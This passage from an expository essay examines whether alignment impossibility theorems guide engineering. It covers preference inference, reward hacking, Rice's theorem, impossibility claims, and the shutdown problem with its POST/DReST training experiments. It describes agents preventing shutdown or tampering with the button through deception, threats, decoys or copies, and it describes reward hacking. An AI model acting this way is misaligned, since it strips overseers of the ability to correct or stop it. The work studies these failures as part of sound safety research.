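If no assumption is practical to break, the engineer can go back and weaken a requirement instead. Researchers have done this with theorems about shutdown, and the work led to a training method. The procedure works better for theorems whose assumptions an engineer can easily change.

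### Inferring what people want from what they do

Some researchers hope to align an AI system by having it watch people, work out what they want, and help them get it. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Most methods assume that people choose the best action, apart from random slips. Real people also make systematic mistakes, so the system has to infer both what a person wants and how they go wrong in pursuing it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer both.

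"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all the person's biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the person's policy *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*. The paper proves that for every policy *π* and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* with *p*(*R*) = *π*. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces *π*. Observed behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

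Suppose Maria buys a lottery ticket every Friday. Here are five explanations:

| What Maria wants | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| To do exactly what she already does | She picks the best action | Leaving everything as it is |
| To avoid everything she does | She picks the worst action | Stopping her from doing any of it |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed habit | Nothing |
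| More money | She overestimates her chance of winning | Talking her out of the ticket |
| Less money | She acts as if she wanted more, and overestimates her chance of winning | Helping her lose money |

All five predict a ticket every Friday. Further observation can't separate them, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows Maria's policy perfectly. Asking her isn't enough either, since her answer is more behaviour. To learn what she wants from it, the system would need to assume that people's answers reflect what they want.

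A wrong guess about the reward function could lead to a very bad result. *Regret* is the gap between the best possible result and the result the system achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the system does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible.

Most people would choose the explanation in which Maria wants money and misjudges her chances, because the others seem contrived. Learning theorists often escape no-free-lunch results in a similar way, by favouring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and argue as follows:

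1. Anyone who has a pair (*p*, *R*) can obtain *π* by applying *p* to *R*, which takes only a short extra program. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than *π*.
2. A short program can also turn *π* into any of the explanations in the first three rows of the table.
3. Those contrived explanations are therefore among the simplest that fit.

Suppose the shortest description of Maria's policy takes 1,000,000 bits, and each conversion adds at most 100. Every explanation then takes at least 999,900 bits. The contrived ones take at most 1,000,100, so they are within 200 bits of the shortest explanation.

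The explanation in which Maria wants less money is just as troublesome because it is about as long as the sensible one. It reverses the sign of the reward and the planner to match. We therefore can't determine whether she wants more money or less by preferring the simpler explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the contrived ones, because it has to include the exact size of every human bias. The problem of the reversed reward doesn't depend on this conjecture. Their results assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is one character long, but only by building the answer into it.

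The theorem excludes every system that infers preferences from behaviour and simplicity alone, whatever its architecture or capability. An engineer therefore has reason not to rely on more data or a larger network to fix such a system. The engineer could instead add what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, assumptions about people's goals or errors that observation can't supply. They note that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions. The engineer could also have the system imitate people without inferring their goals, but it would then struggle to outperform them.

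The theorem doesn't identify the right assumption. A system that assumes people's mistakes are random, for example, will wrongly infer that a person who keeps making the same mistake wants the result. To choose a better assumption, an engineer needs facts about human psychology, which a theorem about all possible policies can't supply. This fits the critics' view that guidance needs further premises, but the theorem does show what kind of premise is missing.

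### Proxy rewards and the policies they must rank

Even if developers know roughly what they want, they usually train a system on a *proxy*, a reward function that is easier to write or measure than the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimizing a proxy could make the true result worse. Let *J*₁(*π*) and *J*₂(*π*) be the total rewards that policy *π* can expect under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* if there are policies *π* and *π*′ such that

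*J*₁(*π*) < *J*₁(*π*′) and *J*₂(*π*) > *J*₂(*π*′).

That is, switching from one policy to the other improves the result by one measure and worsens it by the other. Two reward functions are *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order, and a reward function is *trivial* if it gives every policy the same value.

A *stochastic* policy can choose among actions with any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions that are not hackable must be equivalent unless at least one is trivial. This rules out a proxy that developers would like to have, one that ignores some details of the true reward but never contradicts it. Such proxies do exist if the set of policies is finite.

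One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth one point to the owner, but the proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. Suppose the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, which gives it eight policies. A policy with a higher proxy score than another cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms. At worst it skips the kitchen while the other policy cleans it, which makes their true scores equal, so a policy with a higher proxy score never has a lower true score.

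If the robot can act randomly, it could follow a policy that cleans only the attic, and only half the time. This policy earns 0.5 points on the proxy and is worth 0.5 points to the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen earns nothing on the proxy but is worth 1 point to the owner. The worse policy now scores higher on the proxy, and it would even if the robot had only a 1% chance of cleaning the attic.

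Enlarging the set of policies leaves fewer safe proxies, because a safe proxy must never contradict the true reward on any pair of policies in the set. With the eight yes-or-no policies, a proxy is safe as long as no room earns more than the other two combined. If the owner divides a fixed number of points among the rooms at random, the chance of meeting this condition is one in four. If the robot can use any probabilities, only an equal division is safe.

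The reason is geometric. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum,

*J*(*π*) = Σ *R*(*s*, *a*) *F*(*s*, *a*),

where *F*(*s*, *a*) is how often the policy takes action *a* in state *s*, with later occasions counting for less. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of these frequencies along which reward rises fastest. If two reward functions define different directions, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other. The set of all stochastic policies has room for such a step, but a finite set may have no policy there.

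The theorem still applies if developers consider only policies that are nearly optimal, or only policies that almost always take the same action in each state, because both sets contain policies that can change slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected the result for finite sets. Suppose there are only two policies, A and B, and the true reward favours A. A non-trivial proxy must favour either A, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, or B, which makes the pair of rewards hackable. The corrected theorem requires that the policies' action frequencies don't all lie on one line.

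The finite case also gives designers limited help. A neural network on a digital computer technically has a finite set of policies, because it has a finite number of parameter settings. But the theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists. That proxy might ignore just one distinction that the true reward makes, and then it could be almost as hard to write as the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues list other options, such as limiting how hard the system optimizes, constraining what it may do, or training it to imitate people. They also stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to bad behaviour. A dishwashing reward is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find that policy.

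*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the result to agents that plan with a *world model*, a learned model that predicts the outcome of each action. The model is exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. Over all stochastic policies, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks policies exactly as the real environment does or one of the two rankings is trivial. Unlike in the earlier result, restricting the agent to a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee an exception.

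The paper's way out is to weaken the requirement, so that a reversal counts only if the two policies differ by more than *ε* in each ranking. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for what happens next are never wrong by more than *δ*. An agent with discount rate *γ* has an effective planning horizon of 1/(1 − *γ*) steps. No reversal larger than *ε* can occur if this horizon is at most

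*H* = ½ [(1 + *ε*) + √((1 − *ε*)² + 4*ε*/*δ*)].

With *ε* = 1, *H* is 11 steps when *δ* = 0.01 and 101 steps when *δ* = 0.0001, so a model a hundred times as accurate lets the agent plan about nine times as far ahead. The formula resembles Carnot's limit but is harder to apply, because *δ* is the largest error across all situations, and an engineer who tests only a sample of them may miss it.

### Programs that check other programs

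Henry Gordon Rice proved a much broader theorem in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. A *semantic* property of a program concerns what the program does, not how its code is written. The property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem states that for any non-trivial semantic property, no program can correctly decide which programs have it. "Never gives a harmful answer" is such a property under any exact definition of harm by which some programs give harmful answers and others never do.

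Suppose a checker could always tell correctly whether a program is safe. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code. If the verdict is "safe", the program gives a harmful answer. If the verdict is "unsafe", it prints "hello" and stops. Either verdict is wrong, so no such checker can exist.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to AI and acknowledge that they are restating established mathematics. The theorem rules out training any kind of system and then running a universal test for alignment. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe, or building a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". Melo and colleagues conclude that engineers should restrict the architecture so that a test can determine whether the system is aligned.

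A neural network without loops performs a fixed number of operations, so it always stops. If its input is *L* bits long, somebody could in principle run it on all 2^*L* inputs and pass each answer to a *judge*, a program that approves or rejects answers. Alignment is therefore decidable for such a network, but the check could take far too long to be practical. At a billion inputs per second, testing every 100-bit input (about 12 characters of text) would take about 40 trillion years.

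Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge during use and replacing every rejected answer with a default answer that the judge accepts. Such a system can never give an answer that the judge rejects. But they recognize that most of the difficulty then lies in writing the judge.

Loops bring back the original problem. A language model writes one piece of text at a time and might never finish, so developers set a maximum length. An agent that calls the model repeatedly adds another loop, and a judge that checks answers one at a time may miss harm that builds up over many steps. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They also propose subtracting from the agent's reward a penalty that grows with time until it exceeds anything the agent could gain by continuing. The counter is more reliable because it works whatever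 the agent's goals are. The penalty stops only an agent that tries to maximize this reward, and training may not produce such an agent.

Guaranteeing that a system stops gives designers little guidance. Melo and colleagues accept that this guarantee makes alignment decidable without making a system aligned, since a harmful program can also stop on time. They also accept that real computers have limited memory, so questions about their behaviour are already decidable in theory. They respond that a check should involve something like 2^80 cases, not 2^1,000,000. This is a limit on the amount of computation, which Rice's theorem doesn't address.

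Their more useful advice is to build systems from components with proven properties, combined only in ways that preserve those properties. They leave applying this approach to language models for future work.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* draws the bleaker conclusion, from related theorems by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave in ways nobody can predict. This is true, in a limited sense, of a machine that can run any program for an unlimited time, because no method can predict for every input whether it will stop. It doesn't follow for a machine with a step limit, because somebody could always predict what that machine will do by running a copy, though the copy might take just as long.

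### When a limit becomes a design rule

The most ambitious version of the defenders' reply comes from Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis whose slogan is "Every fundamental limit of AI is also a design rule." Guo's formal definition has three conditions:

- An engineer can calculate the boundary from observable facts about the system.
- Crossing the boundary provably reduces some measure of performance by a stated amount.
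- Respecting the boundary leads to a definite engineering rule.

Guo's main example is an estimate of how many steps a transformer can reason through before its accuracy collapses. For a model with *L* layers and internal width *d*, the estimate is 2.74 × ln *L* × √(ln *d*), or about 27 steps with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Guo advises letting the model reason by itself up to that depth, adding repeated checks up to twice that depth, and handing longer problems to an external tool.

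This guidance is specific, and an engineer can calculate the estimate before deploying the model. But the estimate relies on the structure of transformers, and the 2.74 comes from fitting a curve to measurements of twelve models. Guo's theorem gives only an upper bound on how the depth can grow with *L* and *d*. The example therefore also supports the critics, since its precision depends on a particular architecture and on experiments.

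Guo says the approach would fail if any of these things happened:

- Nobody could define a design rule strictly enough to exclude trivial negative results while still covering Guo's examples.
- One of the other results turned out to be only a heuristic.
- Combining results gave no stronger guarantee than the separate parts.

One of Guo's own proofs, about a market in which *n* AI agents bid for tasks, has trouble meeting the requirement about combinations. Bidding rules discourage agents from misreporting their skills, and cryptographic checks catch agents that secretly run a less demanding computation. Let *ε* be the chance that an agent misreports and *V* the value of the most valuable task. Guo finds that the expected loss can be about *nεV* with the checks alone, but claims a loss of at most about *εV*, plus a negligible term, with both protections.

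The proof derives a bound of *nεV* for the combination but drops the *n* in its last step. If we keep the *n*, the combination has no better guarantee than the checks alone, unless the bidding rules also reduce *ε*. In Guo's example with three agents and *ε* = 0.16, both bounds are about 0.48*V*. Guo also reports one other successful combination, one failed attempt and four open cases, so we can't conclude from this flaw whether the approach works in general.

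Guo's definition of a design rule is also stricter than the slogan. The planning horizon for world models nearly meets it, with a number of steps as the boundary, the size of the possible reversal as the loss, and planning less far ahead as the rule. Rice's theorem doesn't specify a loss. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues doesn't specify how much true reward a bad proxy would lose, and Armstrong and Mindermann's doesn't establish which assumption about human error to use. These three theorems can still redirect research, but they are not yet design rules by Guo's definition.

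### Claims that no safe system is possible

Two papers from 2025 claim that nobody can build machine learning systems that are both safe and highly capable. They rely on very demanding or unusual definitions of safety.

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) counts a policy as perfectly safe only if it causes no harm on any possible input, and requires a proof that covers the worst case. Yao argues that safe policies take up zero volume in the space of all policies. That would matter if developers picked policies at random, but training doesn't do that. Members of a set with zero volume can still be easy to find, as whole numbers are, even though they take up zero length on the number line.

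Yao also argues that checking safety is coNP-complete, which would mean that no known method is fast on every large case. Particular cases can still be easy, so engineers can respond as they can to Rice's theorem, by building systems that are easier to check.

Perfect safety is possible for a useless system, such as one that refuses every request, if refusals count as harmless. The filter that Melo and colleagues describe could make a more useful system safe if somebody wrote a perfect judge. Yao's best argument is that nobody can write one. Developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for good behaviour, but they would need such a list to produce a complete set of training examples. This is a serious objection to perfect safety but a weaker one to very good safety, because learners can generalize from incomplete examples, as image classifiers do with new photographs.

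Yao says the results also extend to small error rates, but *The Alignment Trap* concludes that three options remain: limiting capability, accepting some risk, or finding methods that don't check behaviour against a specification.

The later paper, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025), reaches a more extreme conclusion. It considers families of networks that can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, and calls catastrophic failures "an inescapable feature of any useful computational system". However, it defines a "catastrophe" as a point where a small change in the input produces a sharp change in the output. This definition includes the point at which a smoke alarm is designed to go off, but no point in a system that gave everybody the same lethal advice.

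The proofs also have gaps. Many networks compute functions made of flat pieces, and Yao counts every boundary between pieces as a catastrophe. But max(0, *x*), for example, has a corner at zero, and its output never changes by more than its input does. For smooth functions, Yao claims that catastrophic points are almost always dense, and cites Hassler Whitney. Whitney's theorem about typical smooth maps of the plane describes folds along curves and cusps at isolated points, neither of which is dense. A family of networks that can approximate a badly behaved function also contains well-behaved networks, and a developer trains one network at a time.

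Even if the conclusion were true, it would not help an engineer choose between debate between AI systems and interpretability research. Yao uses it to dismiss both, along with automated verification and several other approaches, because each method would itself need a universal approximator.

A proof that no design is perfectly safe would settle whether to build anything only if every imperfectly safe design were unacceptable. People fly in aeroplanes even though some crash, so a design can carry some risk and still be acceptable. If every design carries some risk, the decision depends on how large each risk is and what the system is worth, and theorems about perfect safety don't provide either.

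In 2016, some researchers at MIRI thought that aligning advanced AI built with familiar methods was probably infeasible. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued more generally that year that claims of the form "problem X can't be solved" are very hard to establish, because they must cover every possible way of solving X. He compared them to the claim that nobody can break into a certain computer system.

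A valid proof covers every member of the class it defines, so Christiano's warning applies mainly to generalizing from that class to everything people might try. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers all methods that use only behaviour and simplicity, but not all methods of learning what people want. Christiano added that strong evidence of real infeasibility would be extremely important, because developers could not then expect to solve alignment quickly after building such AI, and people would have to coordinate to prevent a catastrophe.

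## From theorems about shutdown to a training method

Research on the shutdown problem began with a list of requirements for an agent with an off switch. Theorems then showed why the requirements conflict, and researchers then developed a training method that targets one assumption in the proofs. Each stage added premises, so the case shows how much of a working method can come from a general result.

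### The shutdown problem

Nate Soares and colleagues posed the problem in a 2015 paper called *Corrigibility*. They imagined an agent with a shutdown button and looked for a suitable utility function. According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), they wanted the function to make the agent shut down when somebody presses the button, give it no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise let it pursue its normal goal. Soares and colleagues also wanted any new agents it built to behave the same way. They found such a function hard to write, because an agent that values shutdown too little will resist it, and one that values shutdown too much will press the button itself.

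*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) reduces the problem to three requirements. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause someone pressing it, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Without the third requirement the problem would be easy, since an agent that does nothing meets the first two. Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents than those of Soares and colleagues, which concern agents that maximize expected utility.

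### Three theorems

Let *U* be what the agent expects to happen if the button stays unpressed, and *P* what it expects if somebody presses it. If the agent leaves the button alone, it thinks the chance of a press is *g*. It can lower this chance to *f* by trying to prevent the press, or raise it to *h* by trying to cause one. Its three actions are therefore gambles:

- Prevent: *fP* + (1 − *f*)*U*
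- Leave: *gP* + (1 − *g*)*U*
- Cause: *hP* + (1 − *h*)*U*

The First Theorem states that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers *U* to *P* will reliably choose Prevent, and one that prefers *P* to *U* will reliably choose Cause. The proof depends mainly on a condition called Better Chances. Writing ≻ for "is preferred to", it says that for any probabilities *p* > *q*,

*X* ≻ *Y* exactly when *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Y* ≻ *qX* + (1 − *q*)*Y*.

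Suppose a research agent cares only about how many facts it finds, and will find 10 if it shuts down tonight and 20 if it shuts down tomorrow night. It thinks the chance that its shutdown button is pressed tonight is 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it interferes to stay on, and 90% if it tries to get itself shut down. It then expects to find 15, 19 and 11 facts respectively, so it tries to prevent the press.

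This theorem has no consequences for an agent without a preference between *U* and *P*. The Second Theorem implies that such cases are rare among useful agents. Suppose an agent's preferences are complete, transitive, and don't depend on which other options are available. If it has no preference between *X* and *Y*, completeness implies that it is indifferent between them, and transitivity then implies that anything it prefers to *X* it also prefers to *Y*.

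An impatient version of the research agent might be indifferent between 10 facts by tonight and 12 by tomorrow. It would then have a reason to block the button if the longer run offers 13 facts, and to press it if the longer run offers 11. Thornley counts the cases for an agent that can find 0 to 5 facts in a short run or a long one and always prefers more facts in runs of the same length. The agent can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one.

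One might hope that the cost of interfering would deter the agent. The Third Theorem counts against relying on this. Write ⟨*i*, *j*⟩ for a run with utility *i* today and *j* tomorrow, and ⟨*i*, off⟩ for a run that ends before tomorrow. A patient agent will give up some amount *e* today for a large enough gain tomorrow, and will refuse an extra *e* today if it costs too much tomorrow:

⟨*i* − *e*, *j* + *ke*⟩ ≻ ⟨*i*, *j*⟩ ≻ ⟨*i* + *e*, *j* − *le*⟩.

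Completeness leaves two possibilities. If the agent likes ⟨*i*, *j*⟩ at least as much as ⟨*i*, off⟩, then it prefers ⟨*i* − *e*, *j* + *ke*⟩ to ⟨*i*, off⟩, so it will sacrifice *e* to avoid shutdown. Otherwise it prefers ⟨*i*, off⟩ to ⟨*i* + *e*, *j* − *le*⟩, so it will sacrifice *e* to bring shutdown about. In Thornley's example, an agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and it doesn't care about an idle step before shutdown. It will give up the 50 facts to stay on and find the 101. More patient agents will sacrifice more, and agents generally need patience to be useful.

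### How the theorems narrowed the search

For each condition, Thornley asks whether engineers could train a useful agent to violate it and whether violating it would make the agent accept shutdown. The table lists the main conditions.

| Condition | Theorems | Meaning | Result of giving it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | All | Other available options don't affect a preference between *X* and *Y* | A known method does this, but its agents have no incentive to keep the button working |
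| Transitivity | All | Preferences carry over from *X* to *Y* to *Z* | No clear benefit for shutdown |
| Backward Induction | First | The agent predicts its next choice and plans accordingly | The agent can't think one step ahead |
| Better Chances | First | The agent wants better outcomes to be more likely | The agent handles risk senselessly |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | First | Moving probability between equally good gambles doesn't matter | No clear benefit for shutdown |
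| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | First | Tampering with the button doesn't matter in itself | Nobody can tell whether the agent's aversion to tampering is broad and strong enough |
| Completeness | Second, Third | The agent can rank any two gambles or is indifferent between them | Thornley's eventual choice |
| Patience | Third | The agent gives up some utility now for more later | The agent is less useful |

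A seemingly natural solution is to train the agent to be averse to tampering, for example by rewarding it for letting a person reach the button. But a capable agent could also mislead that person, make threats, build a decoy button, or create copies of itself that ignore the button. Trainers could penalize every trick they thought of and still not know whether the agent had learned a general aversion to tampering or only to avoid those particular tricks. By the Third Theorem, a patient agent may be willing to sacrifice a good deal to find a trick that the trainers didn't penalize.

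Thornley's first survey of the conditions found none that clearly passed both tests. He then explored dropping completeness. This blocks the Second and Third Theorems, because an agent with a preferential gap between a short run and a long one can still have that gap after either run improves. The First Theorem doesn't assume completeness, so it still holds, but the preference for *U* or *P* that triggers it need not arise.

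The theorems produced this shortlist but didn't determine which option to choose. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead modifies an agent's goal so that the agent accepts shutdown and updates. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) arrives at incomplete preferences through a separate argument, which treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI system assists a person.

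### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley calls the proposal POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is one complete run of the agent. The agent should have preferences between many runs that end at the same time, and none between runs that end at different times. The research agent would prefer 10 facts to 5 if both runs ended tonight, and 20 to 12 if both ended tomorrow. It would have no preference between a run that ended tonight and one that ended tomorrow, however many facts either produced.

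Training an agent to have this pattern requires defining preference in terms of behavior that a trainer can observe. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) count an agent as preferring *X* to *Y* if it would always choose *X* over *Y*, and as lacking a preference if it would choose between them at random.

An agent that chooses at random between short and long runs might seem likely to resist shutdown half the time. Thornley and colleagues reply that an agent in the wider world seldom chooses a run length outright. It chooses between gambles, most of which give some probability to each length. Suppose the research agent can spend effort on blocking the button:

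| Action | If the run ends tonight | If it ends tomorrow | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 facts (90% likely) | 20 facts (10% likely) | 11 |
| Block the button | 8 facts (10% likely) | 18 facts (90% likely) | 17 |

An agent that maximizes expected facts blocks the button. The POST agent should leave it alone, because blocking means two fewer facts whichever night the run ends, and its only other effect is to shift probability between run lengths, among which the agent has no preference.

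POST alone doesn't imply this. Thornley and colleagues add several assumptions about competent agents, and the most important is that an agent with no preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. An agent that did would be like someone who agrees to settle a question with a coin toss and then pays to bias the coin. From these assumptions they derive the *no-payment rule*, which says that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between run lengths. They also assume that resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off for at least one run length and better off for none. If blocking the button didn't leave the agent worse off for any run length, the rule would not forbid it. They describe the argument as plausible but "somewhat speculative".

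### A reward for varying the length

The training takes place in *gridworlds*, which are small grids of squares where an agent moves about and collects coins. Each run ends after a fixed number of moves unless the agent steps on a button that delays the end. The agent plays a series of runs in the same gridworld and can't remember the earlier ones. In run number *i*, a coin of value *c* earns the reward

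λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *k* is the number of run lengths available, and *a* is the number of times the agent has already chosen its current length in this series. The divisor *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, so the best short run and the best long run have the same basic reward. Thornley and colleagues call the scheme DReST, for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories".

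In a series of two runs with two possible lengths and λ = 0.9, the multiplier for the first run is 1. For the second, it is 0.9^½, or about 0.95, if the agent repeats its earlier length, and 0.9^−½, or about 1.05, if it switches. Switching every time would give the agent the higher multiplier, but it can't do this without memory. If it chooses the long run with probability *p* each time, its chance of repeating a length is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is smallest when *p* = ½. The agent therefore does best by choosing the length at random with equal odds and then collecting as much as it can in the time available. Thornley and colleagues prove that this holds for every series of more than one run.

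### The first test

They measured two things. *Usefulness* is the average share of the available coin value that the agent collects, where "available" means available in a run of the length it chose. *Neutrality* is the entropy of its run lengths,

−Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*),

which is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses equally between two.

In the main gridworld, a run lasted four moves, or eight if the agent pressed the button. The best coin within reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Each agent was a table of probabilities for each action in each situation. The researchers trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins, for 131,072 runs each.

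The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button. They scored 0.936 for usefulness and 0.199 for neutrality, which is about the neutrality score an agent would get by choosing one length 97% of the time. The DReST agents scored 0.900 for usefulness and 0.995 for neutrality, and they learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

Outside a gridworld, trainers often won't know the divisor *m*, so the researchers removed it in another gridworld and varied one coin's value from 0.01 to 100 while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10, so a rough estimate of *m* may be enough.

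This experiment tested whether the reward scheme produces the intended behaviour in the environment where the agent was trained. It couldn't test whether the behaviour carries over to new situations, because the researchers trained a separate agent for each gridworld.

### Neural networks and language models

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 gridworlds, then tested them on 200 with designs not used in training. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice questions that described such gridworlds in words. A later version of the paper covers two larger language models and 40 families of tasks. In the table, "before" means training with an ordinary reward for the first three systems and no extra training for the last two.

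| System | Usefulness before | Usefulness with DReST | Neutrality before | Neutrality with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained with PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.747 |
| Network trained with A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.966 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.998 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.944 | 1.000 | 0.709 | 0.999 |

The gridworld networks' gain in usefulness surprised the researchers. Networks trained with the ordinary reward did better than the DReST networks on the training gridworlds but worse on the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST networks from fitting the training set too closely.

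The larger language models also answered 500 questions that tested the no-payment rule. As in the example with the research agent, a model could make a later shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score for every run length. Doing so raised its expected score. The training questions had offered only choices with certain outcomes, so the test shows whether a habit learned on those choices extends to gambles, as the theory predicts.

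It extended partially. Training lowered the average probability of paying from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama, whereas an agent that obeyed the rule would never pay. The result looks better if each model always gives its most probable answer. Qwen would then have paid on 59% of the questions before training and on less than 1% afterwards, and Llama on 53% before and none afterwards.

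Further questions tested whether the models had learned the rule itself. Qwen favoured changing the shutdown time when this improved the score for every run length, and it was close to indifferent when the change left those scores unchanged. Llama was reluctant in both cases, so it may have learned to leave shutdown alone in general. That behaviour is safe in these questions, but it isn't what the theory describes. The experiment had no comparison group of larger models fine-tuned with an ordinary reward, so some of the change might come from fine-tuning itself, though Qwen's selective pattern is some evidence against this.

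### Objections

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that the First Theorem describes the dangerous cases. The theorem's agent considers shutdown when nobody has asked it to stop. A person's request is evidence that continuing would turn out badly, and an agent that cares about human wishes would also be reluctant to disobey it. Such an agent would violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thornley wants a safeguard for agents whose training went wrong and who may not care about human wishes. Thorstad answers that an imperfectly aligned agent is very different from one that ignores emphatic warnings of catastrophe, and he asks for evidence that training would produce the second kind. The theorem can't provide that evidence, because it takes the agent's preferences as given.

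He also argues that POST makes agents perform worse. Suppose a gridworld offers a coin worth 2 in a short run and one worth 4 in a long run. An ordinary agent collects 4 every time and a perfectly neutral one averages 3, but both score 1 for usefulness. If the second coin were worth 400, the averages would be 400 and 201, and both usefulness scores would still be 1.

Cullen and colleagues chose this measure because an agent that always takes the longer run has the preference they want to remove. They expect a deployed agent to behave like someone who is certain they can't affect when they will die but still makes long-term plans, though they haven't tested this yet. The reply is reasonable for jobs in which other people decide how long the agent runs, but weaker for jobs that the agent can finish only by securing more time, because the no-payment rule forbids it from giving anything up to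 get it.

Researchers also disagree about whether incomplete preferences would last. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that such preferences lead agents to pursue strictly dominated strategies, which would give a capable agent a reason to complete its preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) offers theorems against this claim, and Thornley's rule for avoiding money pumps is also meant to counter it.

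Later training may be a bigger threat than money pumps. The gridworld networks trained with an ordinary reward ended with a neutrality of zero, which suggests that further training with such a reward could undo the effect of DReST. Developers could also apply the DReST multiplier to later rewards, but they would have to put the agent in the same situation many times and keep it from remembering the earlier attempts. This is easy with a written question and harder with a long task in the outside world.

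The researchers accept that gridworlds and short questions are far simpler than the settings they care about, and they plan tests in which language models operate computers and websites. They also acknowledge that POST might be as hard to instil reliably as alignment itself, which would make it a poor backup. Thornley expects it to be easier, because a program can observe a run's length exactly and the rule is simple. Nobody has yet compared how well POST and other safety conditions hold up in unfamiliar situations.

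One of the 2015 requirements also remains unresolved. In a discussion of the later results, one of the researchers conceded that POST alone doesn't guarantee that an agent won't build others that resist shutdown. Exact copies would share its preferences, and people would probably notice any other agents it built, because the no-payment rule would stop it from using resources to hide them.

### What came from the theorems and what came from training

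Thornley's theorems apply to any agent that meets their conditions, whether it is a gridworld agent, a neural network or a language model. They gave researchers a reason to distrust useful agents with complete preferences and identified completeness as something to remove. Few engineers would otherwise have thought of rewarding an agent for choosing at random when to stop, so the theorems contributed substantially to design. But they gave no method for producing preferential gaps, and no assurance that an agent with gaps would accept shutdown.

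The method works only with learning algorithms that can settle on a random choice. REINFORCE, which trained the first agents, can do this because it adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, as do PPO and A2C. Standard versions of Q-learning cannot, because they estimate the value of each action and take the best. An older proposal, safe interruptibility, works with Q-learning but not with methods that adjust probabilities directly. In a 2017 gridworld test, an agent trained with an algorithm based on Q-learning allowed interruptions, while one trained with A2C learned to resist them. An engineer who accepts all three theorems therefore still has to know which learning algorithm the system will use before choosing between the two proposals.

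The reward scheme pushed the agent to vary run lengths, and the proof that it works assumes an agent that finds the best possible policy. The environments had run lengths that a program can count, identical starting points, and a way to withhold memory. Moving from choices with certain outcomes to gambles requires assumptions about competent agents, and only the experiments could show how far the two language models tested satisfy them.

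## General results that tell researchers where to look

Some defenders of general theory expect it to help researchers decide what to measure, what to search for inside a system, or which failures need explaining, but not to rule out designs. Almost any theorem can give researchers an idea of where to look, so this defence is easy to make. It is convincing only if they look there and find something they would otherwise have missed.

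### World models in capable agents

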